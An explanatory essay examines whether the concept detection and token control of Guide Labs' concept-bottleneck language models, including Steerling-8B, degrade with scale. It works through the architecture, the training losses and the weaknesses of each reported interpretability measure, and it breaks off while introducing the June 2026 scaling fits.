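# Do interpretability properties such as concept detection and token control degrade as language models scale?

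## The question, and how a language model with a concept layer works

A language model is a neural network that predicts text in small pieces. It makes each prediction using billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone why it predicts one word rather than another. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain this. Most of its methods look for meaningful patterns inside a trained model. A smaller line of work instead adds a layer to the model whose units stand for concepts with human names, such as "dessert" or "contract law", and trains the network so that its predictions pass through that layer.

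A concept layer may stop working as the model grows, and whether it does is unresolved. Guide Labs, a company that trains models with such layers, raised this concern about its own design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), writing that larger networks have "more capacity to route around bottlenecks and blur whatever structure you've ...". The bottleneck here is the concept layer. Training favours whatever predicts well, and a larger network has more ways to satisfy the constraint formally while predicting by other means.

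If the worry is right, concept detection and token control should both get worse as models grow. Concept detection is how reliably the unit for a concept switches on in passages that contain the concept. Token control is how much a concept's influence is concentrated on a few words. A "dessert" unit that raises the chances of "cream", "cake" and "pie" has more token control than a unit that slightly raises the chances of hundreds of unrelated words. Ismail and colleagues reported that neither property declined across the sizes they trained. Guide Labs built those models, produced the concept labels and took the measurements, so the result needs a close look. Another question is whether either measure would fall if a network had found a way around the layer.

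### What grows when a model grows

"Scale" is a loose word. Model size is the number P of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training data is the number D of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts text before a model processes it. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, and it follows roughly from the other two:

C ≈ 6PD

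The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameter during training takes about four more. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, as does training one with 10 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. A graph of interpretability against compute puts these two models at the same position on the compute axis, although the larger one has ten times the capacity to bypass a concept layer and a tenth of the text from which to learn what the concepts mean.

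### From hidden state to word

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer passes a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. After the last layer, each position has a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarises the token there and its context. We write h for this list and d for its length, which is the width of the model.

The last step is simple by comparison. For every token y in its vocabulary the model stores another list of d numbers, W(y). It multiplies h and W(y) entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the logit of y, a raw score:

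ℓ(y) = h · W(y)

The softmax function turns the logits of all tokens into probabilities, and tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities. The table of all the lists W(y) is the output head. It is linear because it only multiplies and adds, so if h is a sum of several parts, the logit is the sum of the scores the parts would get separately. The concept layer depends on this property.

### Superposition

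The usual reason for expecting larger models to be harder to interpret is superposition. A list of d numbers marks a point in a d-dimensional space, which has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens and many abstract meanings in a few thousand dimensions, according to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. So the network uses directions that overlap. On a flat sheet of paper, two arrows at right angles can represent two concepts without interference, but any third arrow points partly along at least one of them, so activating its concept partly activates another. Someone who inspects a single direction then finds a mixture of concepts.

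Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the expectation that a larger model packs more features into the same space, which makes it harder to reverse engineer. This is less certain than it sounds, because larger models usually have wider hidden states too. Guide Labs offers the extra room as a possible explanation for results that point the other way. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found that single neurons in ordinary networks, which the field had long thought too mixed to study directly, are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly.

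### Structure that arises and structure that designers impose

Superposition concerns structure that emerges without being built into a language model's training objective. If a model develops a "dessert" direction, it does so because the direction helped prediction, and a researcher has to find it afterwards, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained on the finished model's hidden states. There may be no single correct set of directions to find, since the same hidden states can be split along infinitely many sets, as Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* points out. A direction that looks meaningful can also mislead. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added to its internal state at four different strengths, which would not happen if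 the direction had one fixed meaning.

With a concept layer, designers choose the named concepts before training, give each one its own vector and build that vector into the computation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a Guide Labs report published in June 2026 and revised in August, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that this design avoids superposition. This is right in the sense that nobody has to search for the "dessert" vector, because it is a parameter with a known location. But the vectors must still overlap, because the largest model has 134,928 of them in 4,096 dimensions, about 33 per dimension.

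As an ordinary language model grows, its concepts may therefore become harder to find. A model with a concept layer has them in the same place at every size, but a larger one may no longer use each concept for what its name describes.

### The concept module, step by step

Guide Labs' concept layer, which it calls the concept module, sits between the transformer and the output head. It works in autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and in diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens.

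Software first cuts the training text into chunks of a few sentences, about 150 tokens each for web pages and 256 for mathematics and code, and labels each chunk with the concepts in it. For example, "Alice likes ice cream" gets the labels Female and Dessert. The labels apply to the whole chunk, with no record of which words each label came from.

Machines do nearly all of this labelling. The June version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a pipeline in which a language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million sample chunks. Further steps clustered, filtered and merged the tags into a library of just over 33,000 concepts. A smaller model, trained as an annotator, then labelled about 11 billion chunks with these concepts. Concepts are called "known" because each has a readable name and the annotator has marked where it occurs.

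During training and use, the module takes the hidden state h of each token and computes an activation between 0 and 1 for every known concept. A sigmoid function squeezes each concept's score into that range separately, so the activations need not add up to 1, and one token can score high on both Dessert and Female. A second small network computes activations for the discovered concepts, which start without labels or names and come to represent patterns the model learns on its own.

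Each concept also has an embedding, a learned list of d numbers. The module multiplies every known embedding K by its activation k and adds up the results:

k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + k₃K₃ + …

It forms a second sum, û, from the discovered concepts in the same way. Something in h usually remains that neither sum accounts for. This is the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û. The output head receives all three parts:

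h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Because the head is linear, the logit of any token y splits along the same lines:

ℓ(y) = k̂ · W(y) + û · W(y) + ε · W(y)

The first two terms split further into contributions from individual concepts. For example, known concept 1 contributes k₁ × (K₁ · W(y)). This breakdown is exact because the terms are the numbers the model adds up to get its score.

The exactness applies only from the module to the word. It is as hard as in any other model to explain how the transformer arrived at h, and therefore why Dessert scored 0.9 rather than 0.2. The June version makes no "global claim about every neuron or attention head".

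### One logit worked by hand

Take a toy model with a hidden state of only two numbers, and let it complete "Alice likes ice …". The hidden state is h = (2, 1). The output head stores (3, −1) for "cream" and (1, 2) for "skating". Their logits are 2×3 + 1×(−1) = 5 and 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, so the model prefers "cream". Two known concepts, one discovered concept and the residual make up the hidden state:

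| Part | Activation | Embedding | Share of h | Adds to "cream" | Adds to "skating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert (known) | 0.9 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Female (known) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| A discovered concept | 0.4 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Residual | | | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Total | | | (2, 1) | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Dessert is the reason "cream" has the higher logit. If "cream" and "skating" were the only two words in the vocabulary, "cream" would have a probability of 73 per cent. Setting the activation of Dessert to zero, with everything else unchanged, lowers the logit of "cream" to −0.4 and that of "skating" to 2.2, and the probability of "cream" falls to 7 per cent. This is the simplest form of steering, which means changing a concept's strength to change the text.

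"Everything else" has to include the residual. The residual is defined as the part of h that the concepts don't account for, so a module that recalculated it after the edit would restore exactly what the edit removed.

### What training adds

Nothing so far ties the unit named Dessert to desserts. That connection comes from training, which adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what its designers want. Guide Labs adds four losses together:

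L = L(language) + λ₁ L(concept) + λ₂ L(reconstruction) + λ₃ L(independence)

The λs are weights, and Guide Labs set all three to 1 for the main training run of its largest model.

The language-modelling loss is the standard one, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. The only difference is that the model predicts the token from the rebuilt state h̄ instead of directly from h.

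The concept loss compares activations with labels, and here the chunk labels cause a difficulty, since the module produces one activation per token. Guide Labs bridges the gap with what it calls OR-aggregation. The chunk contains the concept if the first token expresses it, or the second does, or the third, and so on. With the activations as probabilities, the chance that at least one token expresses concept c is

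1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2)(1 − k at token 3) …

One token with a high activation for a concept is enough to give the whole chunk a high probability for it. Suppose the concept Dessert has activations of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 on the four words of "Alice likes ice cream". The product of the complements is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.065, so the chunk's probability is about 0.94. If the concept is on the list of labels, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, here 0.07. If all four activations were 0.1, the chunk's probability would be 0.34 and the loss 1.07.

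The loss is stricter for absent concepts. An activation of just 0.01 on each of 150 tokens already gives the chunk a probability of 0.78, so training has to push the activations of absent concepts very close to zero. Ismail and colleagues describe concepts that the annotator left unmarked as "unknown", not "negative", but the loss counts them as absent, so training also pushes down concepts that the annotator missed. The two versions of the 2026 report calculate the loss differently. The June version applies the formula to every token in the chunk and sums the loss over concepts, while in the August version Madsen and colleagues count only the masked tokens and take the average.

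Discovered concepts have no labels, so their target is what remains of the hidden state h after subtracting the embeddings of all the concepts listed in the labels, each at full strength. This remainder is the part of h that the known concepts would leave unexplained if the module detected them perfectly. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between û and this remainder. If the known and discovered concepts both match their targets, the residual is zero.

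The discovered concepts could still duplicate the known ones. The independence loss measures how much the entries of k̂ and û vary together across many tokens, and it is zero when they have no linear relation. In the main training run, the reconstruction and independence losses update only the small network and the embeddings behind the discovered concepts, not the transformer or the known concepts.

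### Teacher forcing

Early in training, the activations of the known concepts are little better than noise, so an output head that learned from them would learn from noise. Even after the activations improve, they can carry information unrelated to the concepts' names, because any useful information they carry lowers the language-modelling loss. For example, a unit called Dessert can end up carrying information about something else as well. Researchers call this leakage.

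Guide Labs counters both problems with teacher forcing. On some training steps, the module builds k̂ from the true labels instead of its own activations and passes it to the output head. Each label is either 0 or 1, so it has no intermediate values that could carry extra information. The first concept bottleneck models, which classified inputs rather than generating text, used true labels this way throughout training. A language model cannot do the same, because nobody supplies labels when it is in use, and it would then have to use its own activations without having trained on them.

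As a compromise, the main training run of the largest model used the true labels with a probability that started at 1, fell to one half by the middle of the run, and stayed there. The discovered concepts have no true labels, so the module used the target of the reconstruction loss instead, with a probability that fell steadily from 1 to one half over the whole run.

### Steerling-8B

The largest model with a concept module is Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. It is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, and each block draws on the blocks before it. The concept module uses about 4 per cent of the parameters and holds 33,732 known concepts and 101,196 discovered ones.

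Storing a separate embedding for each discovered concept would take about 414 million numbers. Guide Labs instead stores the embeddings as the product of two smaller tables, which together hold about 27 million. This restricts the embeddings to a 256-dimensional subspace of the full 4,096 dimensions. By the end of training, the module uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts for each token, so the list of contributions to a logit is short enough to inspect.

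Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, with 1.2 trillion in the main run and 150 billion in a second stage that had more mathematics and code. The rule of thumb 6PD, or six operations per parameter per training token, puts the total at 6.5 × 10²² operations. Guide Labs gives 7.6 × 10²² because its formula also counts operations in the concept module and in attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens in a transformer.

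Guide Labs' original design had two parts instead of three. In December 2025 the module passed on only k̂ + û, and every logit consisted only of concept contributions. Ismail and colleagues used the word "residual" for the part that the discovered concepts represent. By February, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) listed a separate residual as a third pathway, and the June 2026 report gives its formula. Guide Labs kept this third pathway because the model predicted clearly worse without it.

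In the December design, a network could bypass the named concepts only through the discovered ones or through leakage. With the residual added to the sum, h̄ equals h regardless of the concepts, so the architecture alone no longer makes predictions depend on them. To counter this, training uses dropout, which randomly deletes the residual at a rate of 10 per cent in the main run and 30 per cent in the second stage. How much predictions then depend on concepts has to be measured.

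## What the measures capture and what they can miss

Since December 2025, Guide Labs has published seven measures of how well its concept layer works. Ismail and colleagues reported AUC for concept detection, along with token control, an independence score and a probing gap. Six months later, Madsen and colleagues changed the formula for independence and replaced the other three measures with concept loss, concept contribution and concept alignment. The two reports therefore measure "concept detection" differently.

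Madsen and colleagues say that their measures of detection, independence and contribution each test "a necessary condition for the architecture to be working as built". A model can meet a necessary condition and still not work, and for most of these measures it is easy to construct an example of a bad model that scores well.

### AUC

AUC stands for "area under the curve", after the graph from which statisticians usually calculate it, but there is an easier definition. Pick one passage at random from those that carry the Dessert label and one from those that don't. AUC is the probability that the model gives the labelled passage the higher Dessert score, with a tie counting as half:

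AUC = P(labelled score > unlabelled score) + ½ P(equal scores)

Suppose three labelled passages score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four unlabelled ones score 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Pairing each labelled passage with each unlabelled one gives twelve pairs. The labelled passage scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Random scores give 50 per cent on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100.

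AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is convenient for comparing models of different sizes, whose activations may be higher or lower overall. But listing the concepts in a passage requires choosing a threshold, and then the rarity of the concepts matters.

In February 2026 Guide Labs reported that Steerling-8B detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2 per cent on held-out text. If a passage contained 10 of the 33,732 known concepts, and the threshold flagged 90 per cent of the concepts present and 5 per cent of those absent, there would be 9 true detections and about 1,686 false ones, so roughly one detection in 190 would be correct.

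These rates are, if anything, better than an AUC of 96.2 per cent implies. If the scores of present and absent concepts follow two bell curves of equal width, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent gives a hit rate of 81 per cent. A stricter threshold with 0.1 per cent false alarms leaves 34 false detections, but it catches only about 3 of the 10 concepts present. Real scores may separate better at the top end than bell curves do, and AUC is a poor measure of that. Steerling-8B uses at most 32 known concepts per token, so nobody has to read a list of 1,695, but the cap doesn't guarantee that the right concepts are among the 32.

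The 96.2 per cent AUC also depends on how Guide Labs averaged over concepts, which it did not specify. In a library of two concepts, for example, one might be present in 50 of 100 passages and the other in just 1. A predictor that never reads the text could give the common concept a score of 0.5 every time and the rare one 0.01. Its AUC would be 50 per cent for each concept taken separately. If all 200 combinations of passage and concept were pooled, its AUC would be 82 per cent, because it always scores the common concept higher. The reported figure would therefore be much better evidence if it were an average of separate AUCs than if it were a pooled AUC.

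### Concept loss

Concept loss is the training loss for known concepts, computed on text that the model has not trained on. With p for the module's probability that a chunk contains the concept, y for the label (1 or 0) and n for the number of known concepts, the loss is

concept loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

averaged over chunks. (The June formula has a sum over concepts instead of an average, but the reported values of around 0.002 can only be averages. Summed over 33,732 concepts, 0.0023 would be 78.) Unlike AUC, this measure depends on the probabilities themselves. A present concept with a probability of 0.01 costs far more than one with 0.5, even if both rank above every absent concept.

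A loss of 0.002 sounds excellent, but almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk, so a predictor can get close to zero by always expecting absence. The useful comparison is with a predictor that ignores the text and gives every concept the same probability r, the average rate at which labels occur. Its loss is

−r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

With 10 labels per chunk, r is 10/33,732, or about 0.0003, and the loss is about 0.0027. The models Madsen and colleagues trained to study scaling have concept losses between about 0.0020 and 0.0028.

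The comparison depends on the number of labels per chunk, which Madsen and colleagues do not state directly. Their evaluation of the annotator, the model that labelled the corpus, covers 4.93 million predicted labels on 597,000 chunks, or about 8.3 per chunk. Earlier in the pipeline, before the annotator took over, the count was lower, with 12.2 million labels on 2.93 million chunks. Guide Labs has also labelled another corpus more densely. In Monson (2026), in *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, the library has 16,790 concepts, and the dataset's card, Monson (2026), in *fineweb atlas*, gives an average of 14.73 labels per chunk. Applying each of these rates to Steerling-8B's library of 33,732 concepts gives the following:

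| Labels per chunk | Where the rate comes from | Loss of a predictor that ignores the text |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | Steerling pipeline, before the annotator | 0.0012 |
| 8.3 | Steerling annotator, held-out chunks | 0.0023 |
| 10 | Round number | 0.0027 |
| 14.7 | FineWeb Atlas | 0.0038 |

The second row is the closest match because the annotator produced the labels for Steerling-8B's training text. The match isn't exact, since the 597,000 chunks come from a set that Madsen and colleagues enriched with rare concepts. Still, 0.0023 is also the example loss that Guide Labs gives on its fitted curve for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

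A predictor that does not use the text can lower its loss further by using each concept's own frequency instead of one rate for all concepts. If 1 per cent of the concepts account for half of the labels, the loss at 8.3 labels per chunk falls from 0.0023 to 0.0019. The real distribution is certainly uneven, since some concepts occur tens of thousands of times in the annotator's training set, even though it was enriched with rare ones.

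A concept loss of 0.002 does not, by itself, show whether a model recognises concepts. For example, a detector that gives every present concept a probability of 0.5 and every absent one 0.002 ranks them perfectly, with an AUC of 100 per cent. Its concept loss is 0.0022, nearly all of it from tiny errors on more than 33,000 absent concepts. When concept loss falls, the model may have become better at recognising concepts, or it may assign absent ones probabilities slightly closer to zero. Telling these apart would require calculating the loss of the frequency-only predictor on the same chunks and reporting how far the model improves on it.

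### The labels behind both scores

AUC and concept loss measure how closely a model matches the annotator's labels, so a model with a perfect score would also reproduce the annotator's mistakes. How accurately the model detects concepts therefore depends as much on the annotator's accuracy as on the model's agreement with the annotator.

To check the labels, Guide Labs had a judge, usually another language model, rate from 1 to 5 how strongly a concept is present in a chunk, and counted a rating of 2 or more as a success (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025, *Atlas*). About 97 per cent of the labels in the annotator's training data succeeded. Monson and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is low. The judge's instructions, which Madsen and colleagues print, define a 2 as a weak or tangential connection, or a surface-level mention. One passage, about the Mesopotamian god Enkimdu, who competes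 with another god for the hand of the goddess Inanna, gets the concept "Divine Feminine Figures" through the tag "goddess-suitors". The label is understandable, but a model that failed to detect this concept would not have misread the passage.

The annotator's labels were looser than those from the earlier pipeline. The judge gave the earlier concepts an average rating of 3.50, and those the annotator predicted on held-out chunks an average of 2.94. Human raters scored samples of 50 chunks at the earlier stages about 0.4 points higher than the judge did, so the judge does not seem to have been too lenient at those stages.

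Both training and scoring treat a missing label as an absent concept. A model that correctly detects a concept the annotator overlooked therefore gets a worse AUC and a worse concept loss. Madsen and colleagues make this point about their annotator, which itself learned from incomplete labels, so they do not rely on its precision (the share of its detections that are correct). The same problem applies equally to the scores of the language models they trained on the annotator's labels.

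Guide Labs is not unusual in this. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the ten datasets that researchers use most to develop concept bottleneck models, the family that includes the concept module, and found noisy concept labels in six and missing ones in five. With such data, a researcher who sees a bad score can't tell whether the architecture or the labels caused it.

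Some researchers generate their data so that they know the correct labels. One benchmark uses pictures of fictional robots built from 7,680 known combinations of body parts, so the correct value of every concept is certain. Another uses Sudoku boards and lets researchers flip a chosen share of the training labels to measure the effect. Nobody can generate a trillion tokens of natural text this way, but researchers could train a small concept-layer model on text with known concepts to measure how far label errors distort these scores.

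The Sudoku benchmark also shows how small detection errors add up. A board is valid only if all 27 of its rows, columns and blocks are valid. If a detector has an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging each one, it rejects a valid board 24 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁷). A language model with a concept layer adds its concepts together instead of requiring all of them, so one error rarely changes the outcome, but it has over a thousand times as many known concepts that it could get wrong.

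### Token control

Detection concerns what switches a concept on. Token control concerns what the concept does to the next word. Ismail and colleagues pass a concept's embedding K through the output head as though it were a complete hidden state, and add up the probabilities of its ten most favoured tokens:

token control = (sum of exp(K · W(y)) over the top ten tokens) ÷ (the same sum over all tokens)

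A high value means that the concept on its own would favour a few words strongly.

Token control is a flawed measure because it depends on the length of the embedding as well as its direction. For example, in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of Steerling-8B's, a concept might give ten tokens a logit of 8 and all others a logit of 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the ten tokens have a combined weight of 29,810 against 99,990 for the rest, so token control is 23 per cent. Doubling every number in the embedding keeps its direction and favours the same ten tokens, but it raises their logits to 16 and token control to 99.9 per cent.

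Doubling the embedding need not change the model's predictions, because the module multiplies each embedding by an activation, and halving the activation cancels the doubling (0.4 × 2K = 0.8 × K). Two models could therefore produce identical text but have token control of 23 and 99.9 per cent.

Token control can change with model size even if concepts stay equally selective. A logit is a sum of d products, where d is the width of the model. If the individual entries of K and W(y) stay about the same size while the width grows from 1,024 to 4,096, the logits of unrelated tokens spread twice as widely by chance, and the logits of tokens that match the concept can grow fourfold. Token control would then rise. It could also fall if larger models happened to learn shorter embeddings. Ismail and colleagues found that concepts "don't become diffuse as models grow", but interpreting that result would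 also require knowing the lengths of the embeddings.

An easy fix is to rescale each concept's embedding before measuring token control, as Madsen and colleagues already do before steering a model with a concept. They rescale the embedding so that its largest effect on any token equals a fixed target. Token control would then depend only on how quickly a concept's influence falls off from its top token to the others.

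Even then, it would not show whether the top tokens are the right ones. A Dessert unit that put all its weight on "breakpoint" and nine other programming terms would score as well as one that favoured "cake". A low score is also not always a fault, because about 80 of Steerling-8B's known concepts describe tone, and a concept such as formality should slightly affect thousands of words.

### Concept alignment

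Concept alignment, which replaced token control in 2026, measures whether the top tokens for a concept's embedding fit the concept. Madsen and colleagues give a language model these tokens, the concept's name and a one-sentence description. The model rates the fit from 1 (no relation) to 5 (most tokens relate directly to the concept). The score is the average rating over a random sample of concepts.

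Alignment depends only on the order of the tokens, so the length of the embedding has no effect on it. It therefore does not measure how strongly a concept favours its tokens. Suppose the Dessert concept gives ten dessert words a logit of 1 and every other token a logit of 0. Alignment could be a perfect 5, even though the ten words have a combined probability of 0.03 per cent. Using the two measures together would be better than using either alone, but Guide Labs has not reported both for the same models.

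Alignment also ignores the words at the bottom of the list, which the concept makes less likely. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept for academic and commercial publishing. It raises the related words "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Penguin", but it also lowers "problem" and "breakpoints", which have nothing to do with publishing. Subtracting the concept to suppress it therefore makes those unrelated words more likely, and they had to add a correction to their suppression method to prevent this.

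Madsen and colleagues point out that no training loss directly ties a concept's embedding to particular words, which makes good alignment more impressive. This is fair for the smaller models and the main run of Steerling-8B, but less so for the finished Steerling-8B. Its second training stage included four phases of 90 steps each in which the software injected a concept's embedding and a loss pushed the model to predict words typical of that concept, which is close to what alignment measures.

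### Whether the judge is reliable

The judge is Mistral-Small-3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model that also wrote the original tags, rated the coherence of the tag clusters, and named and described the concepts. If it interpreted a phrase oddly in those earlier steps, it may accept the same interpretation when judging.

Madsen and colleagues ran a human study that answers part of this objection. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words most characteristic of chunks with that label. They ranked words by lift, which is how frequent a word is in those chunks divided by how frequent it is overall:

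lift = P(word | concept) ÷ P(word)

A word that makes up 1 in 10,000 words in dessert chunks and 1 in a million elsewhere has a lift of about 100. Nine people who saw only these lists named each one and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. They said yes in 55 per cent of their responses, were unsure in 27 per cent, and found the words incoherent in 17 per cent.

In a second round, eight people rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one. They preferred the machine-written names, which averaged 3.98 out of 5, to the names people had written in the first round, which averaged 3.50. Names belonging to other concepts, chosen for their similar meaning, averaged 2.72, so the machine-written names do describe their concepts and don't merely sound fluent.

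Madsen and colleagues conclude that the study supports using a language model in place of human judges of alignment. I think this goes too far, because supporting it would take a study in which people and the model rate the same lists of top tokens. In this study, people rated names against words drawn from text, and no model judge took part. The study shows that the names are good, but not whether the model can tell a good list of tokens from a mediocre one.

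Human raters gave wrong but related names a score of 2.72 rather than 1, and a language model probably wouldn't give them a 1 either. A simple check would be to have the judge also rate each list of tokens against the name of a neighbouring concept. This would show how much of an average score of, say, 3.8 a model gets just for producing tokens on the right general topic.

### Concept contribution

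The measures so far describe concepts one at a time. Concept contribution describes how much of a prediction comes from the concept module as a whole. The logit of a token is the sum of a known part, a discovered part and a residual part, and the measure compares their sizes without regard to sign:

concept contribution = (|known| + |discovered|) ÷ (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

A value near 1 means that the residual is small next to the other two. Guide Labs reported over 84 per cent for Steerling-8B in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues later gave 0.876. The following cases, of which the first is the word "cream" from the toy model in the previous section, all have about the same score:

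| Case | Known | Discovered | Residual | Logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cream" in the toy model | 4.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Discovered concepts dominate | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Concepts cancel out | 10 | −9 | 3 | 4 | 0.86 |

In the second case, named concepts supply a tenth of the logit. The formula adds known and discovered concepts together, so a model would keep its high score even if it moved nearly all its computation into unnamed units. This is the measure's most serious gap, because the worry about larger models is that they will bypass the named concepts.

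Madsen and colleagues showed the effect on real models by comparing a full table of embeddings for the discovered concepts with the compressed version that Steerling-8B uses. The full table raised concept contribution from about 0.80 to about 0.90 because it gave the discovered concepts, which are unnamed, more capacity. The alignment of the known concepts stayed the same.

In the third case, the known and discovered parts are large but nearly cancel, and the residual supplies three quarters of the final logit. A subtler problem is that softmax probabilities stay the same when every logit rises by the same amount, so a part that adds 8 to every token's logit does not affect which word comes next. If the concepts add 8 to both "cream" and "skating", and the residual adds 1 to "cream" alone, the concepts' contribution for "cream" is 89 per cent, yet only the residual makes "cream" more likely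 than "skating". Measuring the difference between the logits of two likely words would avoid this problem.

A more direct test is to remove the residual and see whether the model still works. Guide Labs did this for Steerling-8B and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the ratio because the test changes the model, but it still doesn't distinguish named concepts from unnamed ones.

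### Independence loss

If the discovered concepts repeat what the known ones already express, a list of contributions is misleading. Turning down Dessert would leave a nameless copy of it at work. The independence loss, which discourages such duplication in training, also serves as a measure of it. It is built from the covariances between the entries of k̂ and those of û over a batch of B tokens. The formula of Madsen and colleagues amounts to

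independence loss = (B − 1) × the average of all the squared covariances

Lower is better. It is a simple form of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, a standard test of statistical dependence.

This form responds only to linear relations. Suppose an entry of k̂ takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and an entry of û is 1 when the k̂ entry is 0 or 1, and 0 when it is 0.5. The first entry completely determines the second, but their covariance is zero. Madsen and colleagues chose the linear version because the output head is linear and contributions to a logit add up. This is reasonable for splitting up a logit, but zero covariance does not show that the discovered concepts are free of information about the known ones.

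Covariance depends on the size of the numbers, which is a bigger difficulty for comparisons. Doubling every entry in both parts makes each covariance four times as large and the loss sixteen times as large, even though the amount of duplication stays the same. A model can also get a perfect score by shrinking û to zero.

The loss also depends on the model's width. If k̂ and û keep the same length while the width doubles, each part spreads over twice as many entries, and the loss falls to a quarter. The models in Madsen and colleagues' scaling study range in width from 320 to 3,840. If the lengths stayed fixed across that range, the loss would fall by a factor of 144 with no change in how separate the two parts are. If the size of individual entries stayed fixed instead, the loss need not fall. Without knowing those sizes, a reader can't tell how much of a drop in the loss reflects better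 separation.

Batch size B enters the loss through the factor B − 1. Even two unrelated parts show some covariance in a finite batch by chance. With independent samples, the expected loss for unrelated parts is the average variance of the entries of k̂ times the average variance of the entries of û. If both averages are 1.25, the expected loss is about 1.56 even with no dependence between the parts. Steerling-8B's reported loss of 1.55 therefore doesn't establish whether its known and discovered parts are independent.

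The independence loss is very sensitive to settings that have little to do with duplication. Madsen and colleagues evaluated the same models before and after a final phase of training, in which the learning rate fell to zero and the module switched to using only its strongest concepts. The independence loss dropped by a factor of 3 to 10, while concept loss, contribution and alignment hardly changed. Values in this report also can't be compared with those in the December report by Ismail and colleagues, which used a formula that summed over all pairs of entries instead of averaging and had no batch factor. Using correlations, which divide each covariance by the spread of the two entries, would remove most of these problems.

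### The probing gap

The probing gap, which Guide Labs reported only in December 2025, also tests whether the concept pathway is distinct. Ismail and colleagues trained probes, or small classifiers, to detect a concept from the concept representation and from what they then called the residual, now the discovered concepts, and took the difference:

probing gap = AUC from the concept representation − AUC from the residual

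If the two AUCs are 0.95 and 0.80, the gap is 0.15. A positive gap means the labelled concepts are easier to read from the pathway meant to hold them. This is expected, because training matches that pathway to the same labels.

Different pairs of AUCs can give the same difference. In this example, the residual's AUC of 0.80 is far above the 0.50 of random guessing, so a good deal of information about the concept sits outside the concept pathway. A model with an AUC of 0.65 for the concept pathway and 0.50 for the residual has the same gap of 0.15, but its residual does no better than random guessing and its concept pathway detects very little.

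A more general weakness of probes is that they show that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. Madsen and colleagues stress this themselves when they criticise other methods. They cite studies in which probes recovered linguistic information from randomised representations, and work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on sparse autoencoders, networks that split a trained model's hidden states into many separate features. In some tests, including probing, random versions of these networks did as well as fully trained ones. A probing gap would be more informative if it were compared with the gap for an untrained concept module, and more so if deleting the concept pathway changed the model's predictions in the way the probe suggests.

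## Model families trained at several sizes

Guide Labs has reported three times on how these measures change as its models grow. In December 2025, concept detection and token control were about the same at every size. In June 2026, all four measures then in use improved with compute. An August 2026 analysis of the June models separated the effect of parameters from the effect of training data. None of the three reports found a decline with size, but the small models in these comparisons had disadvantages that could by themselves make the measures improve with size.

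### December 2025: three sizes

Ismail and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models in three sizes (Small, Medium and Large). At each size they trained one model with a concept module and one without, using the same transformer and data.

Token control and the AUC for known concepts both stayed flat across model sizes. The independence score improved with size, which Ismail and colleagues call counter-intuitive. The probing gap stayed positive.

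This is good evidence against a collapse, but three sizes are too few to reveal a slow decline, especially in AUC. A fall in AUC from 96.5 to 96.0 per cent would look flat on most charts, even though the share of passage pairs that the model ranks wrongly would have risen by one seventh, from 3.5 to 4 per cent.

### June 2026: four levels of compute

The June study was much larger. Madsen and colleagues trained models with a concept module at four levels of compute (1, 3, 11 and 30.9 × 10¹⁹ operations). At each level they compared four to six model sizes, giving the larger models fewer tokens to keep compute about equal. The transformers, which lacked the module, came in nine sizes from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters. Every model had the same library of 33,732 known concepts and the same number of discovered concepts.

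They then fitted a curve to each measure m as a function of compute C:

m(C) = e ± A × C^(−β)

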